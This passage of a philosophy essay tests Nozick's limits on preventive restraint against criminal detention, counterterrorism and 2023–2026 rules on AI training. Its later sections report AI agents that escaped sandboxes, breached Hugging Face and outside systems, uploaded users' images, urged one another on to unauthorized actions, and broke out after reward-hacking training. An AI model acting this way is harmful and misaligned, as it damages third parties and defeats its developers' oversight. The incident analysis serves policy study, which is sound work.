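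Paul Robinson, a scholar of criminal law, attacked this practice in a 2001 *Harvard Law Review* article on preventive detention that officials disguise as criminal justice. *Incapacitation of the Dangerous*, a book chapter that makes the same case, warns that people will stop trusting a criminal justice system that regularly imposes undeserved sentences, and that the system will then control crime less effectively. The disguise also makes for bad prevention, because a judge fixes the thief's twenty-five years at the start, though the thief will probably be much less dangerous at fifty than at thirty.

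Robinson would separate punishment from prevention. The thief would serve the year he deserves, and the state could hold him longer only if he is dangerous, in an openly preventive system where officials would have to keep justifying his detention. Calling the extra time preventive doesn't explain why his danger justifies it, so Robinson's proposal still needs one of the other grounds. The proposal could also make detention easier to expand. Once the Supreme Court classified Hendricks's commitment as civil, he lost some of the protections that a criminal defendant has.

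Husak would keep prevention within the criminal law. He argues that punishment may aim to prevent future crimes as long as no one is punished more than they deserve for what they have culpably done. A dangerous person could therefore be detained only for an offence they had already committed, and only for as long as that offence deserved. Husak has said he might relax this limit if the stakes were high enough.

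The most dangerous people are often not the most culpable. A nineteen-year-old is more likely to commit another violent crime than a man of fifty, but many people think his immaturity makes him less to blame. If desert sets the limit, the court must release the younger man first, even though he is more dangerous. The legal scholar Stephen Morse concludes that desert cannot justify much more preventive detention unless we give up fairly uncontroversial ideas about what people deserve. Husak's system would therefore be fair, but it would sometimes release people whom everyone has good reason to fear.

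### Suspected terrorists

After the attacks of September 2001, many governments were unwilling to risk leaving people they thought dangerous free. In *Preemption*, Dershowitz, whose work on prevention Nozick had recommended in 1974, would allow such detention in some cases. He considered it together with pre-emptive war, censorship and compulsory vaccination, and complained that governments were acting early in all of them without a settled body of law. He wanted societies to decide openly how many mistaken detentions they would accept to prevent a given harm, as they do when they say that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. This is more candid than disguising prevention as punishment, but it weighs the detained person's liberty against the harm prevented, which Nozick's side constraints were meant to rule out.

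Leese took up Nozick's argument in 2017, prompted by the attack in which Anis Amri drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market. German officials had already classified Amri as a potential terrorist. As Leese reads Nozick, the state has no moral standing beyond that of the individuals who make it up, so it can't override a suspect's rights for the common good. He offers Nozick as a "fail-safe" in debates about counterterrorism, which otherwise rely on just war theory or on weighing harms against benefits.

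The base rates support his caution. If 10 out of 100,000 people on a watch list were going to carry out an attack, the tool from the earlier example would flag 8 of them and about 10,000 others, or 1,250 harmless people for each attacker. Real tools have a much weaker record. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review, identified six studies that looked back at known cases, and none showed that a tool could predict who would attack. One study compared people who had carried out attacks with people who had been stopped in time. Five of the tool's warning signs differed between the groups, but two of those were more common among the people who had been stopped. Both groups had meant to attack, so the comparison partly measures how good the police were.

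A safeguard without exceptions would still be dangerous, because one attacker with a lorry can kill a dozen people in a minute. But Nozick's principle protects only suspects who have not yet decided to attack. If investigators can show that a man has chosen a target and started looking for a lorry, they can arrest him under Ferzan's account or the loosest version of Nozick's. The hard cases are those in which they know a man admires terrorists and talks about martyrdom but have no evidence that he has decided to attack. On Nozick's view, they may watch him as long as the watching crosses no boundary, and they must be ready to act quickly.

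## Limits on AI training since 2023 and the argument from liberty

Limits on AI developers, like restraints on dangerous people, can be mild or harsh. A ban or cap forbids training runs above a certain size. A licence requirement forbids a run until an official approves it. Reporting and audit duties let a company go ahead but require it to disclose its risks or let outsiders check its precautions. A voluntary pause binds only the companies that agree to it. Neither the European Union nor any American state requires a company to get permission before it starts a training run, and most of the laws passed so far mainly require companies to provide information.

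### The pause letter and the first compute thresholds

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter was not binding, but it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that no pause followed.

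Legislators needed a test that officials could apply more easily than "more powerful than GPT-4", because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until training is over. Several chose a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban applies. Engineers can estimate a training run's total computation beforehand from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 30,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

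In 2024, California's legislature used that number in the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, usually called SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. An official analysis, which Druzin and colleagues quote, described the target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

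Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Computation is easy to measure, but using it to identify dangerous models would produce false positives for harmless giant models and miss dangerous small ones. Risk tools for offenders have the same weakness.

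The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies that put models on the European market, wherever their headquarters are. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A company may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends, but it doesn't have to stop training because it crossed the threshold. The Act bans some applications of AI outright, but Druzin and colleagues complain that it does not directly address the risk of human extinction.

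### Laws that protect computing

Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows state, county and city governments to restrict lawful private computing only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means.

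Supporters say the Act is meant to make the government justify its restrictions, but the Act doesn't forbid the government from acting before harm occurs. Its open-ended list of compelling interests includes preventing nuisances from data centre buildings, and a legislature that wanted to cap training could argue that protecting its residents' lives also qualifies. The legislature would have more trouble showing that a cap was demonstrably necessary, since there is little evidence about a training run larger than any before it. The right in the Act is still weaker than Nozick's side constraints, because it gives way to a compelling interest.

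An earlier version of the Montana bill required the ability to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power stations. Legislators replaced this with a requirement that the operator write a risk management policy, which may be done after the system is in use. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), which urges Michigan to pass a similar law, wrongly says that Montana's Act requires a shutdown mechanism.

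Other states have been slower to follow than supporters hoped. New Hampshire's House passed a bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill in June (FastDemocracy, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, 2025). None of these laws could prevent a federal limit on training.

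### Reports and audits in New York and Illinois

California passed a milder law in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York largely copied it. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

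The original version of New York's RAISE Act applied to models above both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. The final version uses California's definition, which has no cost test. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that negotiators lowered the fines and dropped the outside audits included in earlier drafts.

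Illinois restored the audits in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Its sponsor said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are complying. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) says this duty begins in 2028, a year after most of the others. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

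The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also covers risks that arise inside the company. It defines catastrophic risk to include harm from developing or storing a model as well as from releasing it, with a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Large developers must send a state agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their own internal use of models. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) adds that they must report critical incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. These duties may embarrass a company into caution, but an alarming summary doesn't bar it from starting its next training run.

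### International bans and an accord without force

An international cap would go much further. Participating countries would forbid training runs above an agreed amount of computation, and would need a way to find data centres that broke the rule. Some supporters of a worldwide moratorium would let a developer proceed once it had proved its model safe. This would be a form of licensing, like the American requirement since 1938 that a company show a new drug is safe before selling it. But if nobody knew how to prove a very capable model safe, the regulator could not approve any, and the licensing requirement would work as a ban.

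Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges governments to act. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty when delay could have serious and irreversible consequences. They don't claim that extinction is likely. Their presumption is almost the reverse of Montana's, because they treat uncertainty about the danger as a reason to regulate. A government could meet the duty they describe with audits or licences rather than a cap.

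In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred favour an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research and consider how to win support for it. Other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents as warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that a useful warning will come in time, and would instead draw on the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI. They accept that this might mean letting automation hurt people faster for a while, which they call ethically dubious. A libertarian would also object that, on Nozick's theory, losing a job to a cheaper competitor crosses no boundary, so the workers' grievance could not justify the ban even if it helped to pass it.

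In September 2026 some developers themselves called for a slower pace. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on how fast they proceed, and that governments cooperate. He committed Anthropic to the first of these steps. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which had paused some of its training that summer, agreed and promised to match that commitment. President Donald Trump refused to slow the industry. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president, and later vowed never to "stifle" it.

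On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promised to monitor its models during training and after release, and to make sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check these controls, and a committee of independent directors will oversee the work.

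The accord is voluntary and commits nobody to a pause. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or single testing method, so companies may choose lenient auditors. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

Nozick would have little reason to object to the accord, because auditing a company that has agreed to it does not cross the company's boundaries without consent. He would have more reason to object if the government had obtained the agreement by threatening something it had no right to do. The people who may be at risk did not sign, so the companies' consent also does not resolve any claims they might have.

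### Reporting to an official is also restraint

Nozick counted even weekly reports to an official as preventive restraint. The summaries that Illinois developers must send to the state closely resemble his example. So if the further-decision principle protects a company that has made no wrong decision, it protects the company from this reporting duty as well as from a cap.

A duty to report what customers might do with a model falls outside Nozick's definition of preventive restraint, but the definition could cover a duty to report what the company does with its own models. Illinois's rule on internal use is therefore more open to his objection than a rule about misuse by customers. The same annual audit might check both, so a single law can be partly preventive restraint.

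The duty to compensate is a much smaller obstacle. A company with $500 million in revenue can write reports and pay an auditor without being disadvantaged compared with the normal situation, so the public would owe it little or nothing under Nozick's principle.

New York will charge large developers a fee to help pay for their oversight. Nozick would let a detention centre charge detainees only for ordinary rent and food. A supervision fee goes beyond that, but he set the limit to protect people whom detention had already made worse off. A rich company would have a weak complaint about a modest fee, though a small laboratory that had to close because of one might have a good claim. New York's law reduces this problem by exempting academic research.

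### Waiting for actual problems

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has long argued for letting people try new technologies and dealing with proven harms afterwards. About a week after the pause letter appeared, he and his colleagues Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole responded to it in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*. They also responded to a writer who wanted governments to be ready to bomb rogue data centres. They argue that courts and agencies can already apply consumer protection law, civil rights law and product recalls to AI, and can develop new rules as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise".

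They list benefits that a pause might delay, including earlier detection of strokes and cancers and cheaper energy from better reactors. They also warn that a pause by democracies alone would help China, and recall that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons. These arguments are mainly about the harm a pause might do, so someone who thought a catastrophe likely enough could accept them all and still want a pause. The argument from liberty must add that a company which has harmed nobody is entitled to continue, and Nozick's theory might support that claim.

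Waiting for proven harm works well when the first harms are small, somebody can trace them to a company, and the company can pay. The harm from a chatbot that gives customers false prices meets all three conditions. The harm from a model that helps someone cause an epidemic may meet none of them, and a court cannot compensate people who have died. Some problems have already occurred, since AI agents broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026. Someone who follows Thierer's rule could therefore consistently support rules about such break-ins now and oppose a cap meant to prevent extinction.

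### Surveillance and delayed cures

Other opponents of a pause are classical liberals, who want the state to stop violence and otherwise leave people mostly alone. They worry less about the first restriction than about what governments would have to do to maintain it. If AI becomes part of nearly every business, they argue, governments could stop further progress only with extensive surveillance and coercion, which would be more burdensome than controls on nuclear weapons. They also doubt that governments and companies would use the extra time well, but they would accept rules against foreseeable harms once people understand the technology better.

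The objection is weak against requiring reports from a handful of companies that own enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but much stronger against a cap meant to last for decades. Chips get faster and engineers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computation, so a fixed cap would gradually stop working. To keep the same capability out of reach, officials would have to keep lowering the cap until it applied to universities and perhaps hobbyists. Rothbard thought that restraint based on risk had no stopping point, and here technical progress would create the pressure to extend it.

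The same opponents argue that a pause would harm people. If a gunman stops a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, the gunman has harmed the patient. They think a government that uses force to delay a cure harms the sick in the same way. A scientist who retires early does not harm them, because he has only declined to help. Some estimate that a ten-year delay would lead to about a billion deaths. That seems too high, since only about 60 million people die each year from all causes, but even a small fraction of those deaths would be terrible.

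Supporters of regulation reply that the use of force does not determine who can sue. A patient could sue a surgeon who walked out halfway through an operation, although the surgeon forced nobody to do anything. If someone forces a scientist to retire, he wrongs the scientist, but people who might have benefited from her later discoveries cannot sue him, because they had no right to her work.

On Nozick's theory, whether a patient has a valid complaint against a pause depends on whether the government may stop the developer. Suppose a factory makes a medicine by a process that could poison the neighbourhood. If the neighbours may forbid the process, patients lose a medicine that the factory had no right to make in that way. If they may not forbid it, the ban wrongs the factory owner, and patients who wanted to buy from him have a complaint too. So the deaths from delay are a strong reason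 to be sure a pause is necessary, but they don't show that the pause violates anyone's rights.

The most careful version of the argument supports speed only if the danger is low. It still excludes one popular reason for delay, that because so many people might live in the future, protecting their existence outweighs almost any loss to people alive now. A supporter of side constraints could agree, since he would not sacrifice some people merely to produce a larger total. But he could still restrain a developer to protect living people whom the developer puts at risk.

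### Paying for the risk beforehand

Some people who want governments to halt advanced AI think libertarians should agree with them. If a neighbour's factory spreads lead dust over your garden, most libertarians would let you demand that he contain the dust or pay for the damage. A person who risks more damage than he can ever pay for also puts a burden on others, because he keeps the profits if things go well and his victims bear the loss if things go badly. On this view, taking such a risk without covering the possible loss is a kind of theft.

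For moderate risks, insurance solves the problem. Suppose 100 people each own $1 million, and each has a one percent chance of causing $10 million of damage. None of them could pay for the damage alone, but if each contributes $100,000, the pool covers the one accident they should expect. This doesn't work for a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to compensate. The proposal would therefore require AI developers to pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk. A company that couldn't afford this would have to stop. The proposal's supporters would prefer a private arrangement in which people refuse to trade with a company that doesn't pay. They turn to governments only because no such arrangement exists.

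Nozick considered paying everyone exposed to a risk the fairest policy in principle but too cumbersome to run. Sending the payments might be easier now than in 1974, but deciding how much to pay would not be.

Suppose AI has a 0.38 percent chance of destroying the world by 2100, and that the loss would be worth twenty times the world's annual output of about $100 trillion. The expected loss is $7.6 trillion, or about $100 billion a year for 77 years. By the same calculation, anyone whose work had a one in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. That may be far too much to ask for such a remote danger, even though the harm figure is too low because it leaves out the value of human life. The threshold rule for risks had the same problem.

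A company might also offer to pay out of its future gains. If it expected to own 10 percent of everything after building a superhuman system, it could promise to take only 9. That promise would be worth more on paper than any premium the company could pay now, but it would not reduce the danger to everyone else.

Critics object that the proposal would let officials charge companies for harm that is only expected. Almost any conduct might then attract a charge if enough people believed it was dangerous. Someone who believes that God will send a hurricane to punish a city's sins, for example, could demand payment from the sinners. The obvious reply is that courts must decide which dangers are real. They can do this fairly well for lead dust, because doctors can measure the lead in a child's blood, but they would find it much harder when experts disagree about whether a new kind of AI system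 could kill anybody.

Some people would also refuse any price. A woman who already has $50 million may have nothing left to buy worth a substantial chance of dying. If the developer needs everyone's consent, her refusal stops the training run. But if it only has to pay what a court thinks fair, she must accept a risk of death in exchange for money she doesn't want. Nozick's reasons for forbidding some boundary crossings even with compensation apply here. So if the risk is serious, his theory supports forbidding the run more clearly than allowing it with compensation.

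Libertarians who accept Rothbard's overt-act rule would reject the proposal from the start, because a developer who might cause an accident years from now has not attacked anyone. Some of them say that a person who fears a plane crashing into his house should move. That answer assumes there is somewhere safer to go, and in a worldwide disaster there would not be.

A more modest libertarian argument supports inspections. Suppose your neighbour is building a nuclear reactor in his shed out of scientific curiosity. You may have a right to stop him if a reasonable person would think the danger high. You lose that right if he publishes his precautions and a competent inspector approves them. If he refuses to show anyone what he is doing, you have more reason to think him dangerous. Nozick's rule about punishment is similar, since it requires good evidence of guilt before anyone is punished.

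The argument would support something like Illinois's audits, but with the auditor judging safety itself. Illinois's auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety plan, whereas the reactor's neighbours would want the inspector to say whether the reactor is safe enough to switch on.

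## Whether building AI is like being a dangerous person

People who favour limits on AI training can point out that a company differs from a man with a violent temper. The company is doing something it could stop, a cap on training would leave it free to do almost everything else, and it isn't a person. All of this is true, but much of it only makes restraint less burdensome, and Nozick's further-decision principle rules out even light restraint when the harm depends on a wrong decision the agent has not made.

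### Conduct, cost and the company form

Building an AI model is an act, whereas being dangerous is a trait that a person has whatever he is doing. Nozick lets others forbid a dangerous act if it could cause harm without anyone making a further decision to do wrong. Starting a training run might be such an act. A dangerous man's reading a newspaper is not, because he would still have to decide to attack someone before he did any harm, unless he is one of the rare people Nozick would regard as mechanisms.

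But the principle also protects many actions, such as buying petrol for a mower or raising an army. So the company's critics have to show not only that it is acting, but that its present activity could cause the harm without a later wrong decision.

A company can also stop building, while a man with a high risk score may have no comparable way out, because the score can depend on his age and on crimes he committed years ago. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause covered the latest models the company meant to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company reports that tightening security brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it stayed in business.

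A limit on training is fairer than preventive detention because a company can avoid the penalty by obeying. But being able to obey doesn't make the limit permissible under the further-decision principle. A country can also stop arming, yet Nozick denies that its neighbours may force it to.

A cap forbids only one activity, so a company under it can still sell its existing models, train smaller ones and rent out its chips, whereas detention stops a person from doing nearly everything. Like the manufacturer, the company would probably have no claim to compensation. But the further-decision principle applies however light the burden is. The lighter burden matters more to someone who thinks, as McMahan does, that a grave danger can sometimes override the rights of a person who has done nothing wrong. Overriding a right to run a particular computation is easier to justify than overriding a right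 to leave the house.

A company also has no life to lose, so Nozick's reason for refusing to sacrifice one person for others doesn't apply to closing a business. But its owners and employees are people, and a ban on training stops them from using their chips and labour as they have agreed to. If each of them may do something alone, it is hard to see why they should lose that right by forming a company, though they don't gain any rights that way either. A chemist who may not risk blowing up her building can't get permission by registering a business. In one respect the company has a weaker case than she does, because its owners usually don't have to pay for damage beyond what the company can afford. Anyone who proposes to let it proceed and compensate its victims afterwards has to explain how the rest of the damage would be covered.

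In a company, it is also harder to tell who has decided what. An engineer may train a model in good faith for a director who already plans to abuse it. If the director started the training run for that purpose, the run is a planned step toward a wrong, and the engineer's innocence doesn't exempt it from restraint. Directors also leave, so the present board's promise not to misuse a model is little evidence of what the next board will do, just as a new government may abandon its predecessor's promises.

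### Three developers with the same odds

Suppose three companies each have a 2.5 percent chance of causing a disaster as bad as a war. Nozick used the same odds, one in forty, in his example of a country that spins a roulette wheel.

One company, the trainer, starts a run in which a new system will attempt tasks using real tools. Its engineers mean well, but there is a 2.5 percent chance that the system will act beyond their control and cause the disaster.

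Another company, the stockpiler, buys a huge number of chips to rent to drug researchers. Experts think there is a 5 percent chance that its directors will one day decide to use the chips for an attack, and a 50 percent chance that such an attack would succeed. Together, these estimates imply a 2.5 percent chance of a successful attack.

The last company, the releaser, publishes a finished model for anyone to download. About 100,000 people download it, and each has an independent one-in-four-million chance of using it to cause the disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is also about 2.5 percent.

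A rule based only on the probability and size of the harm would treat all three alike. Nozick's check, in which we imagine that the agent is certain not to make the later wrong decision, distinguishes them.

Even if everyone at the company training the system were conscientious, the chance of disaster would still be one in forty. Once the training run has started, the system could get out of control without anyone doing anything else wrong. Others may therefore forbid the run if the risk is serious enough, and Nozick thought a one-in-forty chance of the damage of war was serious enough. The figure must include only the risk that remains with conscientious people in charge. If half of the 2.5 percent came from the chance that a supervisor would deliberately ignore an alarm, that half would not count, leaving 1.25 percent.

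If the stockpiler's directors were firmly committed to doing no wrong, the chips would pose no danger and would help people discover medicines. So the principle protects the purchase, even though it is as likely to lead to disaster as the trainer's project. Others may watch the company, and chip makers may refuse to sell to it, since refusing to trade crosses no boundary. But others may use force only once the directors decide on the attack. If the directors decided on it before ordering the chips, the purchase is not protected.

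Even if the releaser's directors were certain never to do wrong, the danger would remain, because it comes from other people. It would disappear if the same were true of all 100,000 users. Nozick's wording doesn't make clear whether to suppose this only of the agent or of everyone, since in his remark about bank alarm plans he imagines that other people will not do wrong either. His final version, which concerns only the agent's own later decisions, neither protects the releaser nor establishes that anyone may stop it.

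To judge someone who releases a model, we also need a view about helping wrongdoers. Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, defends one that leans towards users' freedom. He would accept guardrails, the restrictions companies build into their products to prevent misuse, only to prevent accidental misuse or as a proportionate way to stop users from violating other people's rights. He thinks we should tolerate other misuse for the sake of liberty. A disaster that kills people violates their rights, so his second reason would cover a guardrail against it. Mills is discussing what companies should do, not what governments may require, but his concern with proportion suggests that a government should ask whether a guardrail would be enough before it forbids release. A guardrail is less likely to be enough for a model people can download, because they can often remove it.

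A real company may be dangerous in all three ways. If the ways rarely overlap, its total risk is roughly

*p* = *p*(process) + *p*(own later wrongs) + *p*(others' wrongs).

Suppose the three parts of the risk are 1 percent, 1 percent and 0.5 percent. Under the further-decision principle, the neighbours must ignore the middle part. They may count the 1 percent from the process, and whether they may also count the 0.5 percent depends on what they think about the releaser. A single estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe doesn't separate these parts. Even someone who believed a very high estimate would have no ground under Nozick's principle for stopping a run if nearly all the risk came from what the developer might later decide to do.

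### From buying chips to testing a model

How far off the last human decision before any harm is may depend on the stage a developer has reached. It is furthest off when a company has only bought chips, because somebody must still design a training run and start it, and the same chips could be used to forecast the weather. Ordering chips for a particular run is different. If the run would be too dangerous for anyone to start, the order is a planned step towards a wrong, even if the company means no harm. There is usually little need to intervene so early, though, because the time it takes to install the chips leaves time to intervene later.

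Early in training, the network only predicts text. It normally takes no actions in the outside world and can do little until somebody connects it to tools. During reinforcement learning, however, the system already acts. Engineers give it tasks that may involve running code or searching for information, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to limit what it can affect. If the system escapes, the last human decisions may have been to start the run and to choose its tasks and tools. People can still stop the run, but like the man who does not blow out his candle, they only confirm an old decision by letting it continue.

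AI systems can reach outside computers while they are still being trained. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company used reinforcement learning in May and June to train several research models that it did not intend to release. It had not enabled internet access in many of the training environments, and it meant most of the agents (copies of a model that can take actions) to work separately. On 12 May an agent left a message for others, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realize that the agents had been communicating.

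Other incidents that summer involved agents that were allowed to search the web. OpenAI confirmed that some of them visited the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission during training, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months*. The company said they had seen only public information, but one agent had republished some of it on an unrelated page, which went beyond its instructions. In at least 53 cases, agents had uploaded ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but not to have their images uploaded to other sites.

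The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that agents also found access keys at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into one of the department's sites, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. The company paused training of its latest models within hours of disclosing the government incidents on 25 September. Reading a public website probably crosses no boundary in Nozick's sense, but copying a user's image to another company's site without permission does, even if the damage is small.

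Testing can be more dangerous than training, because testers sometimes switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. In July OpenAI tested several models on difficult cybersecurity problems in an isolated environment, with certain safeguards disabled. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, where they ran code on dozens of servers. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that they downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. By then the models had also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the models' behaviour "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

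Anthropic then looked for similar problems in 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest in April, models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software from a model ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had meant the models to attack only fictional targets and had told them that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that provided the test environment. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the incidents before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

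Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This shows how an event that is very rare in any one run can become likely when a company carries out many thousands of runs. The rate isn't an estimate of the danger of AI in general, since Anthropic reviewed only runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

### Using a model inside the company and releasing it

A company often uses a new model before anyone outside can. Employees may let it write code or work on the company's computers for hours, and the last human decision may be an employee's choice to give it access. That employee need not mean any harm or know that a safeguard is missing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new controls meant to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Someone could also steal the model's parameters, which would put a company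 that never meant to release its model in much the same position as one that released its model deliberately.

A company that releases a model but keeps it on its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If it learns that customers are using the model to plan an attack and keeps serving them, it has made a new decision for which it must answer. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can't take it back. Any later misuse then depends on what those people decide, but an accident caused by the system itself may happen without anyone making another wrong decision.

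### What the incidents of 2026 show

The 2026 incidents count strongly against the argument that a company should be free to train any model it likes because a model can hurt nobody until the company releases it. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the breach at Hugging Face, and no person decided that the model should go there. The test was already running under settings that made the breach possible, so the harm required no further wrong decision by the engineers. The engineers resemble the man with the careless bonfire, whom others may stop under the loosest version of Nozick's principle if the risk is serious enough.

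The incidents do not show that a training run is dangerous in itself. The worst of them happened during tests in which the companies had chosen the tasks, how isolated the models were, and which safeguards to leave out. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its models did. Anthropic is judging its own product, but the companies' later changes also suggest the danger depends on the conditions in which a model runs. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation and closer monitoring, and Anthropic has asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed.

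Anthropic also tested whether faulty training could have contributed. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were vulnerable to reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In simulated versions of that summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly. If the simulations are a good guide, two training runs of the same size can produce systems that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

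This supports regulating how companies train and test more than it supports a cap on computation. A huge run inside a well-sealed system may endanger outsiders less than a smaller one with a route to the internet. A supporter of a cap could reply that companies can't be trusted to choose safe settings every time. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic had flagged problems in more than a tenth of its training environments that spring, and its reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings. If careful companies keep making such mistakes, the mistakes are part of the risk of starting a run. The incidents alone don't show how much of that risk rules on isolation and monitoring could remove.

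### Careless release

Suppose a company should test its new model for two months but releases it after two days, and the model then causes a disaster that nobody at the company wanted. Nozick's principle depends on whether a further "decision for wrong" comes before the harm, and he doesn't say whether a careless decision counts as one.

Oddly, the more readily we treat careless release as a decision for wrong, the more we protect the training that came before it. If careless release is such a decision, the training could have led to the disaster only through a further wrong decision, so the principle protects the training, and others must wait to intervene until the company is about to release the model. If it isn't, no wrong decision came between the training and the disaster, and others had a reason to forbid the training.

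Suppose that when a run begins, there is a 2.5 percent chance that the finished model will cause a disaster after release. Malicious release accounts for 0.5 percent and careless release for 1.5 percent. The other 0.5 percent is the chance that the company will take every reasonable precaution and still be mistaken. If only malice counts as wrong, Nozick's check removes 0.5 percent and leaves 2 percent. If carelessness counts too, 0.5 percent is left.

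Nozick's theory favours counting carelessness as wrongdoing. It requires a hangman to establish guilt before hanging someone. By the same rule, a company that knows its model could kill people if it is unsafe does wrong by releasing it without a proper check. On this view, others are permitted to stop a careless release, but fear of one gives them no reason to stop a training run.

That protects the company only from objections about what it might do with the finished model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before anyone had to decide whether to release them. The view also depends on someone being able to stop the release. If a company could publish its model overnight, inspectors who had to wait for the decision to release it might act too late, as X might if it waited for Y to finish arming.

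### Whose decision is an AI system's?

The trainer's case assumed that the disaster needs no further decision once the run starts, but the system itself may do something that looks like deciding. In the 2026 incidents, the agents often generated text working through what to do next before acting. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems. The agent paused, and another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

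One answer is that an AI system is a mechanism, however complicated. Engineers set it going, and its later outputs depend on its parameters and on what it encounters. Their unpredictability makes no difference, just as it made none with the super-device. Present law fits this view, since, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, it treats AI systems as their companies' property, without rights or duties of their own. If a system is a mechanism, its developer has brought about whatever it does, and others may forbid the training run when the risk is high enough.

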